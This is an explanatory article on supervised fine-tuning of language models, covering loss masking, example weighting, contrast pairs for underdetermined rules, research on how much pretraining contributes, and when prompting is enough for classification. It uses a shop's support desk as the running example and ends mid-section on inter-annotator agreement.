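# Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations: how example pairs teach a language model to classify, extract, escalate and refuse

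## What a demonstration is and how training uses it

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training of a language model on pairs of a request and the response the model should give. Each pair, along with any context the model needs to answer, is a demonstration. Developers use SFT to turn a model that only continues text into an assistant. They also use it, on a smaller scale, to fit an assistant to one job, such as sorting messages, extracting fields from a document, handing a case to a person (escalation) or declining requests the model should not fulfil (refusal). OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* lists classification, output in a specific format and correcting failures to follow instructions among the uses best suited to SFT.

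Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method to two developments. Researchers stopped building a separate system for each language task and began to phrase every task as text in, text out, so that a single model could train on all of them. Around the same time, GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, made it common to adapt a model by putting a few worked examples in its input. Explicit training on large collections of instructions and responses made that kind of generalisation far more reliable.

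### Tokens, messages and the chat template

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce text, a program picks a token based on these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities, to make the model good at predicting the next token across an enormous body of text.

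A pretrained model continues documents. In Lambert's example, a model given the question "What is the capital of France?" may add the same question about Germany and then Italy, because lists of questions are common in text. An instruction-tuned model, one that has been through SFT on instructions and responses, replies that the capital is Paris. The fact was probably already in the pretrained model, and SFT made the answer the likely continuation.

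The worked examples from here on use an invented online shop. Its support desk wants a model that sorts incoming messages, extracts order details, escalates disputed charges to a member of staff and refuses to disclose other customers' data. A demonstration for the sorting job might have four parts. The system message holds standing instructions, including the permitted labels. The request is a customer's complaint that the shop charged £42 twice for one order. The context is the order record, which shows two payments. The response is the label "disputed charge".

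The model accepts only one flat sequence of tokens, so a chat template joins these parts. The template is a short piece of code that wraps each message in special tokens marking who is speaking and where the message ends. Templates traditionally support three roles (system, user and assistant), so the order record usually goes in the system message or the user's message. When the model is in use, the sequence stops just after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model writes from there until it produces an end marker. In a demonstration, the desired response and its end marker follow that opening marker, so the model learns both what to write and where to stop.

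Templates differ between model families. A developer who trains with one template and deploys with another gives the model sequences unlike any it trained on. Open-source tools store the template with the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, so the mistake is easy to avoid. Lambert supplies a script that shows how quickly training on well-formed sequences changes a model's output. It trains a small pretrained model on an existing set of human-written examples and prints the model's output every 50 steps. At first the model rambles, repeats the prompt and garbles the role markers, but after a few hundred steps it answers concisely and stops.

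### The loss

Training needs a number to reduce, and that number is the loss. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, gives the usual definition for SFT. For one demonstration, with $x$ standing for everything before the response and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the response tokens, it is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

In words: take the probability that the model gives each demonstrated token, take the natural logarithm, change the sign and add up.

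Suppose the response consists of three tokens, "disputed", "charge" and the end marker, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8. Their losses are 0.69, 0.11 and 0.22, which sum to 1.02. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, 1.02 is also the negative logarithm of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36, the probability that the model would write the whole response. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, while a token with probability 0.01 adds 4.6.

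The trainer then calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, and moves each weight a small step that way. After one step, the probability of "disputed" might rise from 0.5 to 0.52. Most of the learning in this example happens at that first token, because the model chooses between labels there. Once "disputed" is given, "charge" is easy to predict. In practice, the trainer processes a batch of demonstrations at each step and goes through the dataset once or a few times. According to Lambert, the step size (the learning rate) is usually 10 to 100 times smaller than in pretraining.

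In the formula, the 0.9 for "charge" is its probability given that "disputed" came before it. The trainer takes "disputed" from the demonstration, even if the model would have written "delivery". Because the model is always trained to continue from a correct beginning, SFT doesn't train it to recover from a mistake unless somebody writes demonstrations that start with one and correct it. This matters more for long responses than for labels.

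### Which tokens count

The sum includes only response tokens. Trainers arrange this with a mask, a 0 or 1 for each token that determines whether it contributes to the loss. *CODEBLOCK* (2026), a paper on training models to write code, states explicitly that masked tokens remain in the sequence the model reads. The complaint about the double payment therefore still influences the label, though the model doesn't have to predict the complaint itself.

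The usual reason for masking the request is that the desk wants the model to answer customers rather than imitate them. Masking also keeps long requests from dominating the loss. If a 300-token complaint precedes a 3-token label and every token counts, the complaint supplies 99% of the terms in the loss, and the model mostly learns to predict how customers word their complaints.

It is less clear whether zero is the best weight for request tokens. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, gave request and response tokens separate weights between 0 and 1. They trained 525 models: 35 weightings for each combination of five fairly small models and three datasets. The usual setting, 0 for request tokens and 1 for response tokens, never had the best average score in any of the 15 combinations. The best weighting scored 6.55%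 higher on average, in relative terms.

That figure overstates the alternative's advantage, because it compares the usual setting with the best of 35, chosen after testing. If the weights made no difference and the ranking were pure luck, any given setting would still come first in none of the 15 combinations about 65% of the time. The gains above 10% in six combinations are harder to dismiss. But the benchmarks measured general knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and conversation, and none resembles a support desk's sorting job.

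The evidence on length is also mixed. Chatterjee and colleagues cite two earlier studies which found that some weight on the request helps when responses are short, as they are for a model that reads long complaints and writes labels. Their own analysis instead favours more weight on the request when responses are long, but it rests on a correlation across three datasets. Masking the request is a reasonable start, and a small weight on it can be tested on held-out examples if there is time.

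When a conversation has several turns, the trainer can also choose whether to compute the loss on only the assistant's last message or on all of the assistant's messages. If all of them are included, the model is trained to reproduce a clerk's wrong answer from early in an old transcript, even if the clerk corrected it two messages later.

Which tokens count in training depends partly on software defaults. According to the *TRL documentation* from Hugging Face, which maintains this open-source training library, the trainer leaves the prompt out of the loss by default for prompt-completion data. For data stored as whole conversations, the developer has to switch on a separate option to count only the assistant's messages. Verma (2026) devotes a chapter of *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, to a masking bug that "silently kills" SFT. Printing one processed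 demonstration and checking which tokens count takes a minute and would expose many such errors.

### Length decides weight

A trainer that handles many demonstrations at once has to combine their losses. It commonly averages the loss over all their response tokens. Every token then has the same weight, so a long response has more weight than a short one.

Suppose a batch contains two demonstrations. One answers a question about a late parcel with a 2-token label, "delivery" and the end marker. The other is a 198-token refusal that explains to a customer why the desk cannot give out somebody else's address. Each token supplies one loss term, so the label supplies 1% of the 200 terms. In a dataset of 900 such labels and 100 such refusals, the refusals make up a tenth of the demonstrations but about 92% of the terms. A team that counted only demonstrations would mistake this for a classification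 dataset.

An alternative is to average within each demonstration first and then across demonstrations, which gives the label and the refusal half the weight each. *LLaDA2.0-Uni* (2026), a report on a model that fills in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right, warns that averaging over tokens lets long sequences dominate, while averaging by example encourages brevity. As a compromise, the model's designers scale each example by the inverse square root of its number of hidden tokens. Applied to the two demonstrations above, that rule would give the label about 9% of the weight.

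A behaviour's share of the loss terms is only a rough guide to its influence, since some tokens have a higher loss than others. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), a study of which training examples damage a model's safety, found that short responses have a higher average loss per token. One cause is that a model trained mostly on longer responses assigns a low probability to the end marker after two or three tokens. If the label's tokens averaged a loss of 1.5 and the refusal's 0.3, the label would supply nearly 5% of the total loss instead of 1%, which is still very little for half of the demonstrations. Anyone judging a dataset should ask how many demonstrations and response tokens each behaviour has, and how the trainer averages the loss.

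### What SFT can and cannot convey

SFT is one of several ways to get the behaviour the desk wants. Take the customer who asks for another customer's address.

Prompting is the easiest remedy. The desk writes the rule into the system message, perhaps with a few examples, and the weights stay as they are. This may be enough, but the text has to accompany every request. SFT moves the behaviour into the weights through demonstrations. Preference training uses two responses to the same request and a judgement of which is better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes its target as a ranking of candidates instead of one curated answer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts and receives a score for each. The score may come from a program that checks, for example, whether an attempt contains the address.

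Verma says that SFT teaches form, preference training teaches taste, and reinforcement learning against a program teaches judgement. Lambert makes a similar distinction between format and style. This fairly describes how laboratories build general assistants, but it understates what SFT can teach a model for a narrow job. A thousand well-sorted messages can teach it substance as well as form, such as which complaints count as disputed charges. The methods also build on one another, since preference training and reinforcement learning need a model that can already give a recognisable answer.

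SFT does not mark any response as wrong. Probabilities sum to 1, so raising the probability of the demonstrated token lowers all the others, regardless of what they mean. Suppose the demonstrated refusal opens with "I". Training then lowers the probability of both "Sorry", which could open an equally good refusal, and "The", which could open a disclosure ("The address is"). It pushes each token down in proportion to its current probability, so if "Sorry" is likelier than "The", training pushes it down harder.

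A preference pair would include the disclosure as the rejected response. Plain SFT does not train on rejected examples, although some special methods do, so it has to convey the boundary through other demonstrations, such as one in which a customer asks for the address on their own order and gets it. Without them, the model may copy the form of the responses without learning the reason for them. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* warns of this problem in reasoning tasks, where raising the probability of reference solutions can produce superficial imitation or memorisation.

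### Who can run it now

For several years, companies have been able to upload a file of demonstrations to OpenAI and get back a customised model. OpenAI is now winding down its fine-tuning platform and no longer admits new users, according to its guide. Its deprecation schedule lists 7 May 2026 as the date it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never run one, and 2 July as the date it stopped accepting them from those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, nobody will be able to start a new job.

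Existing fine-tuned models keep running only until OpenAI retires their base models. It retires GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, two of the three models the guide offers for SFT, on 14 January 2027. A model trained on the platform's last day would normally run for about a week.

Other hosted services exist, though the evidence for them is weaker. Microsoft announced that it would keep offering training of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to existing customers of its Foundry platform, and that new customers could join until 31 March 2026. Tessl, a software vendor, reported after OpenAI's announcement that Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude could still be fine-tuned through the cloud services Vertex AI and Amazon Bedrock. Such terms change within months, so buyers should confirm these offers with the providers.

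The shop depends least on a vendor's plans if it uses a library such as TRL to train an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download. Updating all the weights of a large model takes a great deal of memory, so many teams use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096. Together, the thin matrices hold 131,072 numbers, 0.8% as many. The shop can store the result as a small separate file, and keep one file for sorting and another for extraction, both used with the same model. The loss, the mask and the demonstrations are the same as in full fine-tuning.

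## What rule a set of examples teaches

Suppose the shop collects 1,000 demonstrations for escalation. In 200 of them, an angry customer disputes a charge and the response passes the message to a member of staff. In the other 800, a calm customer asks about parcels, sizes or returns, and the response answers the question. The shop wants the model to escalate disputes. But a model that escalated angry messages would also give the right response to all 1,000 messages, so it could reach the same loss as one that escalated disputes.

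The examples underdetermine the rule, meaning that more than one rule fits them all. Two other rules also fit: escalate only angry disputes, and escalate any message that is angry or a dispute. The four rules give different results only for messages that are not in the dataset.

| Rule | Calm dispute | Angry complaint about a late parcel |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate disputes | escalate | answer |
| Escalate anger | answer | escalate |
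| Escalate only angry disputes | answer | answer |
| Escalate anger or disputes | escalate | escalate |

More data of the same kind doesn't help. Ten thousand angry disputes would fit all four rules as well as 200 do.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, tested a small version of this problem with arithmetic. Each of their 200 training examples contained two numbers and an answer. The first number was always two less than the answer and the second two more, so "add 2 to the first" and "subtract 2 from the second" both fitted perfectly. They then tested the model on pairs such as 17 and 5, where the rules give 19 and 3. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, used the first number in 65.3% of its answers and the second in the other 34.7%, so every answer followed one of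 the two rules. The examples had taught the arithmetic, but something else determined which number the model used, perhaps its pretraining or the way the task was written, with the first number in Chinese numerals and the second in English words.

A cue in the training examples can reduce a model's accuracy even when the cue is right only most of the time. In another experiment, Gao and colleagues trained the same model to choose among five diagnoses for invented patients. Some case histories included an early suggestion that added no evidence and was correct in 70% of the training cases where it appeared. The fine-tuned model got 65.8% of the test cases right without suggestions and 37.0% with misleading ones. Misleading suggestions would probably also reduce the accuracy of a model that hadn't been fine-tuned, so the training data may not account for the whole drop.

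### Contrast pairs

A contrast pair is two similar requests that need different responses because of one relevant difference. The desk can make one by copying an angry dispute and changing its subject. "This is a disgrace, you charged me twice" goes to a member of staff, while the model answers "This is a disgrace, my parcel is four days late". Both customers are angry, so the pair rules out "escalate anger" and "escalate anger or disputes". A second pair, with one polite query about a double charge and one about a parcel, rules out "escalate only angry disputes", which leaves the intended rule, "escalate disputes".

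Two pairs are logically enough to settle the rule, but in training a model could still reach a low loss by following anger in general and memorising two exceptions. The desk should therefore write many pairs, with different products, wordings and degrees of anger, and check that they don't introduce a new cue. If every angry parcel complaint opens with "This is a disgrace", the model may learn not to pass messages with that phrase to staff.

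The best evidence that such examples work comes from Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which also published the training data. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traced one of the model's odd habits to about 250 demonstrations that correct a false premise. In one, the user asks when James Watt invented the airplane, and the response is that he didn't. Tülu 3 learned to make such corrections, but it also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, which he did. The examples fitted both "reject false attributions" and "reject questions of the form *when did X invent Y*" equally well.

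Murray and colleagues then trained models with varying numbers of these rejections and of correctly answered questions about real inventions. Removing rejections or adding correct answers reduced the false denials, and the models still rejected more than 90% of the false attributions in every run. The 250 examples came from a dataset with some 11,000 other prompts that teach the model to push back. Leaving those prompts out also lowered the rate of false denials, so demonstrations written for another purpose can reinforce a rule.

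Using a larger model does not remove the need for this work. The versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights were trained on the same SFT data, and all three learned the unwanted patterns that Murray and colleagues measured across sizes.

Writing the rule into the training prompts looks like an easier remedy. Gao and colleagues tried it by adding a sentence to each arithmetic example that named the number to use. When they removed the sentence for testing, the model followed the first number in 54.2% of answers after training that named the first, and the second number in 51.6% after training that named the second. The sentence had done little to settle the choice. Their own method did far better, at 96.3% to 100%. It trains on the loss

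$$L = L_0 + \lambda\,(L_+ - \gamma L_-)$$

where $L_0$ is the ordinary loss, $L_+$ is the loss when a correct statement of the rule precedes the example, and $L_-$ is the loss when a wrong statement precedes it. The numbers $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of the additions. Because of the minus sign, training makes the demonstrated answer less probable after the wrong statement. This requires changes to the training code, whereas contrast pairs only require more demonstrations.

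### Listing the rival rules first

The number of rules that fit a dataset doubles with each kind of message the dataset lacks, because a rule may treat that kind either way. Two yes-or-no features, such as whether a message is angry and whether it raises a dispute, give four kinds of message. If two of those kinds are missing, four rules fit. A third feature, whether the message mentions a sum of money, raises the number of kinds to eight. If all the disputes in the dataset mention a sum and none of the other messages do, the dataset still has only two kinds, so six are missing and 64 rules fit.

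Most of the 64 rules are bizarre, such as escalating calm messages only if they dispute a charge without naming a sum, so nobody needs to write examples to exclude them all. It helps to list the plausible rivals to the intended rule before writing any demonstrations.

The desk can start by writing the intended rule in one sentence, then list what else the planned escalations will have in common that the other messages won't. Obvious candidates are tone, length, a sum of money and the word "refund". Less obvious ones include the hour the message arrived and the clerk who wrote the response. Each candidate gives a rival rule. For each rival, somebody writes a message that should get a different response under the intended rule, along with the right response. If no real customer would ever send such a message, the rival does no harm and can be dropped. If two experienced clerks disagree about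 the response, the desk still has to settle its rule, because more data won't resolve the disagreement.

Some unintended rules are hard to foresee. Tülu 3 sometimes writes program code in reply to ordinary questions phrased in elaborate English. Murray and colleagues found that the word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its training data, 85% of them in a single coding dataset. They found the pattern by working backwards from the bad responses. A language model first writes ten short descriptions of every training request and ten of every training response. A search then takes a description of the unwanted behaviour, finds the 1,000 most similar response descriptions and counts which request descriptions accompany them. For "provides extensive code examples", 831 of the 1,000 matches came with requests described as using formal vocabulary. For a dataset of a few hundred messages, a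 spreadsheet with one column per suspected feature would serve much the same purpose.

### Rules for reading a request

Demonstrations also teach a model how to interpret what a customer writes, and they can be ambiguous here too. For example, a customer with two identical open orders, placed a minute apart, might write, "I clicked twice by mistake. Please cancel my orders." The literal request is to cancel both orders, but the customer evidently wants to cancel only the duplicate. If the customer's words and purpose agree in every demonstration, the dataset doesn't show which the model should follow when they conflict.

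A contrast pair can show the model which rule to learn. Suppose a second customer has the same two orders on record and writes, "I'm moving abroad on Friday. Please cancel my orders." The model should cancel both. The order record and the instruction are the same for both customers, so neither can explain why the model should cancel only one order for the first customer. Without the second example, the model could learn to cancel one of any two identical orders, whatever the customer's reason.

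Other requests are ambiguous even to a sensible clerk. Suppose a customer with two open orders writes "Cancel my order". A wrong guess could cancel an order the customer wants, so the demonstrated response is to ask which one. If the same customer writes "Where is my order?", the model can report on both, and a question would only waste time. The intended rule is to ask when the possible readings need different actions and a wrong guess would do harm. But if all the clarifying questions in the dataset follow short messages, the examples also fit the rule "ask whenever the message is short". The desk therefore needs examples of short messages that get an immediate answer, such as "Cancel my order" from a customer with only one open order, and of long messages that need a question.

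Some rules hold only under a particular system message. During the week, the shop's system message says that staff are available, and the model escalates a disputed charge at once. The weekend version says that nobody will be there until Monday, so the model records the dispute and tells the customer when to expect a reply. To teach this, the desk writes examples with the same complaint under both system messages and a different response for each. It should also vary the wording of the messages, because otherwise the model may learn to link the weekend behaviour to one exact text and fail when somebody edits the opening hours.

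A model trained without a system message may also show less of its trained behavior when deployed with one. When Murray and colleagues put other text before the invention questions, Tülu 3 denied true inventions less often, even if that text consisted of more examples of denials. They suggest that the model had learned the pattern only for questions without context. The habit they measured was unwanted, but a wanted one may fade in the same way, so the desk's demonstrations should include the system messages it will use in deployment.

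### Does SFT teach the rule or bring it out?

Where the examples leave a choice open, what the model learned in pretraining can help settle it. Researchers disagree about how much of the final behaviour comes from pretraining.

The best-known position is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* (2023). They based it on a capable assistant they had made by fine-tuning a pretrained model on 1,000 carefully chosen demonstrations, drawn from sources such as Stack Exchange, wikiHow and their own writing. The hypothesis holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learned almost entirely during pre-training" (quoted in Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, 2026), and that fine-tuning teaches the model which format to use with people.

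*Response Tuning*

If pretraining already supplies the ability to follow instructions, a model might not need to see any instructions in fine-tuning. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) tests this with a method called Response Tuning, which removes the request and the marker that opens the user's turn from ordinary demonstrations. Each training sequence contained only the marker for the assistant's turn and the response. The loss covered the response tokens as usual, but the model had to predict them without seeing a request. At test time, the request was included in its normal place.

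The Response Tuning experiments used four pretrained models, with 2 to 9 billion weights, and three datasets, including LIMA's. Three students rated the models' responses to 805 test instructions. Before fine-tuning, the models gave acceptable responses 1% to 6% of the time. After Response Tuning the range was 81% to 97%, and after ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same data it was 86% to 99%. Even training on 1,000 news excerpts that another model had rewritten in a friendly assistant's tone was enough to make Llama 3.1 8B answer instructions.

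Pairing requests with responses did make the model follow instructions more precisely. On a benchmark that splits instructions into separate requirements, Llama 3.1 8B met 69% of them after Response Tuning, which trains on responses alone, and 77% after ordinary SFT. One instruction asked for keywords in brackets after each question, separated by semicolons. The response-tuned model put them before the questions and used commas, which is a failure when a program reads the output.

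An and colleagues also mixed 500 refusals into 1,000 ordinary responses, again without the requests that had prompted them. After training on responses from one dataset, Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, refused 88% of unsafe test requests, up from 42%. It refused 92% when trained on the request-response pairs. The smaller Gemma 2 2B refused only 45%, compared with 90% when trained on pairs. The refusals included reasons, for instance that the model would not help with violence towards animals. Much of the rule was therefore in the responses, and a model that understood them could apply it.

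A label teaches the model much less. If the complaint is deleted from a sorting demonstration, only "disputed charge" is left, and the model can learn little from it beyond how often the label occurs. Pretraining may well have taught the model to link those words to a double payment, but it can't teach the shop's own convention that a refund more than 14 days late also counts as a disputed charge. The model can learn that only from a demonstration that includes the complaint or from a written instruction. An and colleagues present Response Tuning as a way to test what pretraining supplies, and don't recommend it for building assistants.

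*How much information fine-tuning adds*

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to make the hypothesis measurable. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at performance level $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model and reaches that level:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

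The program might contain a prompt, a set of training examples or a file of added weights. The hypothesis is then that many hard tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute the true minimum length, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short programs that work, and their figures are upper bounds on that minimum.

Some of those programs are tiny. One program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised a pretrained model with 32 billion weights to 72.2% on a set of school mathematics problems. The pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on their own. This way of counting favors small sizes, since it leaves out the software libraries and uses the model itself to compress the text. Even so, 545 bytes are too few to teach a model arithmetic, so it must have had the ability already.

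The main objection comes from a finding by Raghavendra and colleagues (2024), reported in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), that style and format stop improving after about 100 examples, while reasoning continues to improve with more. Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer that a short program may be enough for a good score while a better score needs a much longer one, which is why their definition includes the level $\delta$. Their own measurements fit that answer, since one smaller pretrained model reached its best mathematics score only with a program of about 6 gigabytes. But they don't specify how short the program or how high the score must be, so almost any result can be made to fit the hypothesis.

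The findings also apply less well to a support desk because the tasks were school mathematics, translation and general instructions, which resemble text that is plentiful on the internet, unlike the shop's conventions. The arithmetic experiment by Gao and colleagues does better than most of this literature at separating the effect of the examples from that of pretraining. The model could not have learned from pretraining that the task was to add 2, so it must have learned that from the examples.

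*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that forcing new facts into a model during supervised fine-tuning makes it fabricate more. The desk is therefore better off putting prices and order records in the context and using its demonstrations to teach the model what to do with them.

*Inside the model*

Comparing a model's internal state before and after fine-tuning is another way to approach the question. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) makes this comparison for Gemma 3 1B, a small open-weight model from Google. One of its four separate training runs used 2,000 examples from MultiNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another.

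At each of its 26 layers, the model represents every token as a list of 1,152 numbers, called an activation. The cosine similarity of two activations is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Chopra compared activations at three layers on held-out examples and averaged the results. The average similarity was at least 0.960 in every run, which suggests that fine-tuning had changed very little.

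He then passed the same activations through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a much longer list, here of 262,144 numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each position is meant to represent one recognisable feature, such as legal language or a bulleted list. On these lists, similarity after the MultiNLI run was 0.874 at layer 7, 0.830 at layer 13 and 0.557 at layer 22. The layer 22 figure comes from the paper's table, but its introduction gives 0.509 for the same comparison.

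A toy case shows how the two measures can differ so much. The lists (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 because the shared 10 dominates. Without the 10s, the remaining (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0. A sparse autoencoder similarly subtracts a fixed baseline and sets weak features to zero, so a small shift in the activation can switch features on or off.

This is one author's study of one small model, and Chopra acknowledges that the pattern may not hold elsewhere. The autoencoder learned its features from the model before fine-tuning, so some of the drop may reflect a poorer fit to the new activations. The study also started from a version of Gemma that had already been instruction-tuned, so it can't test LIMA's claim about turning a pretrained model into an assistant. It does show that nearly unchanged activations are weak evidence that fine-tuning made only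 superficial changes. A feature that switches on after training might represent a newly learned rule or an existing ability put to a new use, and the similarity score is the same in both cases.

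## Writing examples for classification and extraction

Before the shop writes demonstrations for its sorting job, it should find out whether a prompt is enough. Typed decision models make this easy to test because the user doesn't have to train them. Such a model takes a text and a question with fixed options, and returns a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. TypeSafe released one such model, Jev, in September 2026, and other vendors have since released models with the same interface.

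In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) replaced the models used in 24 language-processing papers with Jev. They kept each paper's label definitions and scoring, and its test data as far as they could. With a prompt and no labelled examples, Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets. Most of the 12 required a single judgement with a plain label, such as whether a statement is true. Jev matched or beat only 4 of the 38 methods trained on the task's own labels, but all 8 of the others. Šuppa and Kopčan picked the papers by hand, 15 of the 24 as likely hard cases, so these proportions don't predict how well a prompt will do on a new task.

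They attribute 18 of the 34 shortfalls mainly to an annotation convention that nobody could guess from the label's name. One dataset sorts hateful posts into six kinds, and its annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups or the supremacy of the poster's own group. Jev gave this label to 85 test posts, but 150 have it in the gold labels, the reference answers used for scoring. Workplaces have such conventions too. *Best of Both Worlds* (Mathur, Popuri and colleagues, 2026) describes how Walmart sorts survey comments into 16 topics. "Snack" belongs under Benefits, and "Train on the equipment" under Development. GPT-3.5, an outdated OpenAI model, filed them under No Complaint and Equipment, while a small model trained on 21,000 labelled comments got both right.

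Šuppa and Kopčan then measured how much 500 labelled training examples would help, on 13 configurations drawn from 11 of the test sets. They calculated how much of the gap between Jev's prompt-only score and the published method's score the training closed. On a set of tweets, Jev scored 60.7, the published method 81.2 and a LoRA model 79.5, so LoRA closed 18.8 of the 20.5 points, or 92%.

| Method | Median gap closed | Median cost to build |
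|---|---|---|
| Jev, adjusted for label frequencies | 23% | $0.04 |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 59% | 0.37 GPU-hours |
| Jev with optimised questions | 72% | $1.66 |
| LoRA on Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 1.03 GPU-hours |

An encoder is a smaller kind of model that reads a text and outputs a label without generating text. For the optimised questions, a program searches for better wordings and fits a small statistical model that turns Jev's answers into a label. Qwen3.8-27B is an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters.

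Besides the 500 labels, every method except the first used another 376 to 1,000 to choose between versions. LoRA was run only once per configuration. The researchers chose 8 of the 13 configurations because conventions seemed to cause a large gap there, which might have favoured the trained models. But the medians barely changed on the five configurations they added later by a fixed rule, at 100% for LoRA, 72% for the questions and 58% for the encoders. Across all 13, LoRA beat the optimised questions by an average of 3.7 points. Whether that justifies maintaining a training pipeline depends on how many messages the desk sorts and how much harm a wrong label does.

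The number of labels a trained model needs also varies widely. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) trained a 4-billion-weight model with a memory-saving form of LoRA. The model overtook Jev with at most 100 labels on two of five datasets and needed up to 2,500 on the others. The shop can't tell in advance how many labels its own job will need. But it can label a few hundred messages, which it needs for testing anyway, run a prompted model on them and read the errors.

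### Why stating the convention may not be enough

If unstated conventions cause the errors, stating those conventions in the prompt should remove many of the errors. To test this, Šuppa and Kopčan took 65 sentences that state a convention from the optimised questions and added them to the original questions. This raised the score by 2.5 points more than adjusting for label frequencies does. The full optimised questions added 14.4 points. Deleting the same 65 sentences from the optimised questions lowered the score by 1.3 points, which could be due to chance.

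The convention explanation is therefore less certain than the count of 18 suggests. A language model drafted the causes, and an author who could see the draft kept 27 of the 34. It is also possible that the conventions matter but can't be conveyed in a sentence. In a dataset about the order of events in news stories, the original question already included the annotators' rule to use the label "vague" unless they were 80% confident of a specific order. An optimised version without that rule scored 62.4 instead of 54.4, although it also drew on 400 labelled pairs. Whatever caused the gap, labelled examples closed much of it.

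Separate evidence suggests that models rely more on a label's name than on its definition. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, deleted every definition from classification requests, and accuracy stayed the same. When they replaced the names with A and B, the definitions alone were enough for classification. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, attached definitions to the wrong names and found that the name can override the definition. The easiest remedy is a better name. For example, if late refunds count as disputed charges, "money owed or disputed" needs less explanation than "disputed charge".

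Fine-tuning doesn't make a model better at following definitions. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, shuffled the definitions among the labels of three political datasets, so that the definition of a rally might appear under "march". On the dataset of protest reports, a Mistral model with 7 billion weights chose the label that matched the shuffled definition for 11% of texts and the original label for 56%. The researchers then trained LoRA models on the unshuffled labels and repeated the test. Agreement with the original labels rose by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points in all six combinations of model and dataset. Agreement with the shuffled definitions rose reliably in only one, by 2 points.

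This is expected when names, definitions and labels always match in training, and shuffled definitions are a harsher test than the small revisions a shop makes. Still, the result suggests that if the shop changes its refund rule from 14 days to 7 and edits only the system message, the fine-tuned model may keep applying the old rule. The desk has to relabel the affected demonstrations and train again.

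Including the guideline text in the training prompt can still be useful. GoLLIE (2023), an extraction model, popularised training with the annotators' guidelines in the instructions. *Instruction-Tuning LLMs for Event Extraction with Annotation Guidelines* (2025) found that guidelines improve performance by helping a model distinguish closely related types of event. However, a model that learns its labels from these definitions may not adjust when the definitions are later edited.

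### A guideline and two clerks

The people writing demonstrations work from a document called the guideline. For each label, it needs a definition, cases to include, cases to exclude and a few examples. The shop's first entry for "disputed charge" might cover any message in which a customer objects to money the shop has taken. It would include double charges and wrong amounts, and exclude questions about a price before purchase.

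Two clerks then label the same 100 messages without conferring. In this table of invented results, the rows are clerk A's labels and the columns are clerk B's.

| | Disputed charge | Return | Delivery | None of these | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Disputed charge** | 12 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| **Return** | 1 | 17 | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| **Delivery** | 0 | 1 | 44 | 2 | 47 |
| **None of these** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 13 |
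| **Total** | 14 | 27 | 45 | 14 | 100 |

They agree on the diagonal, 12 + 17 + 44 + 10 = 83 messages. Some of that agreement would happen even if both clerks assigned labels at random at their usual rates. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

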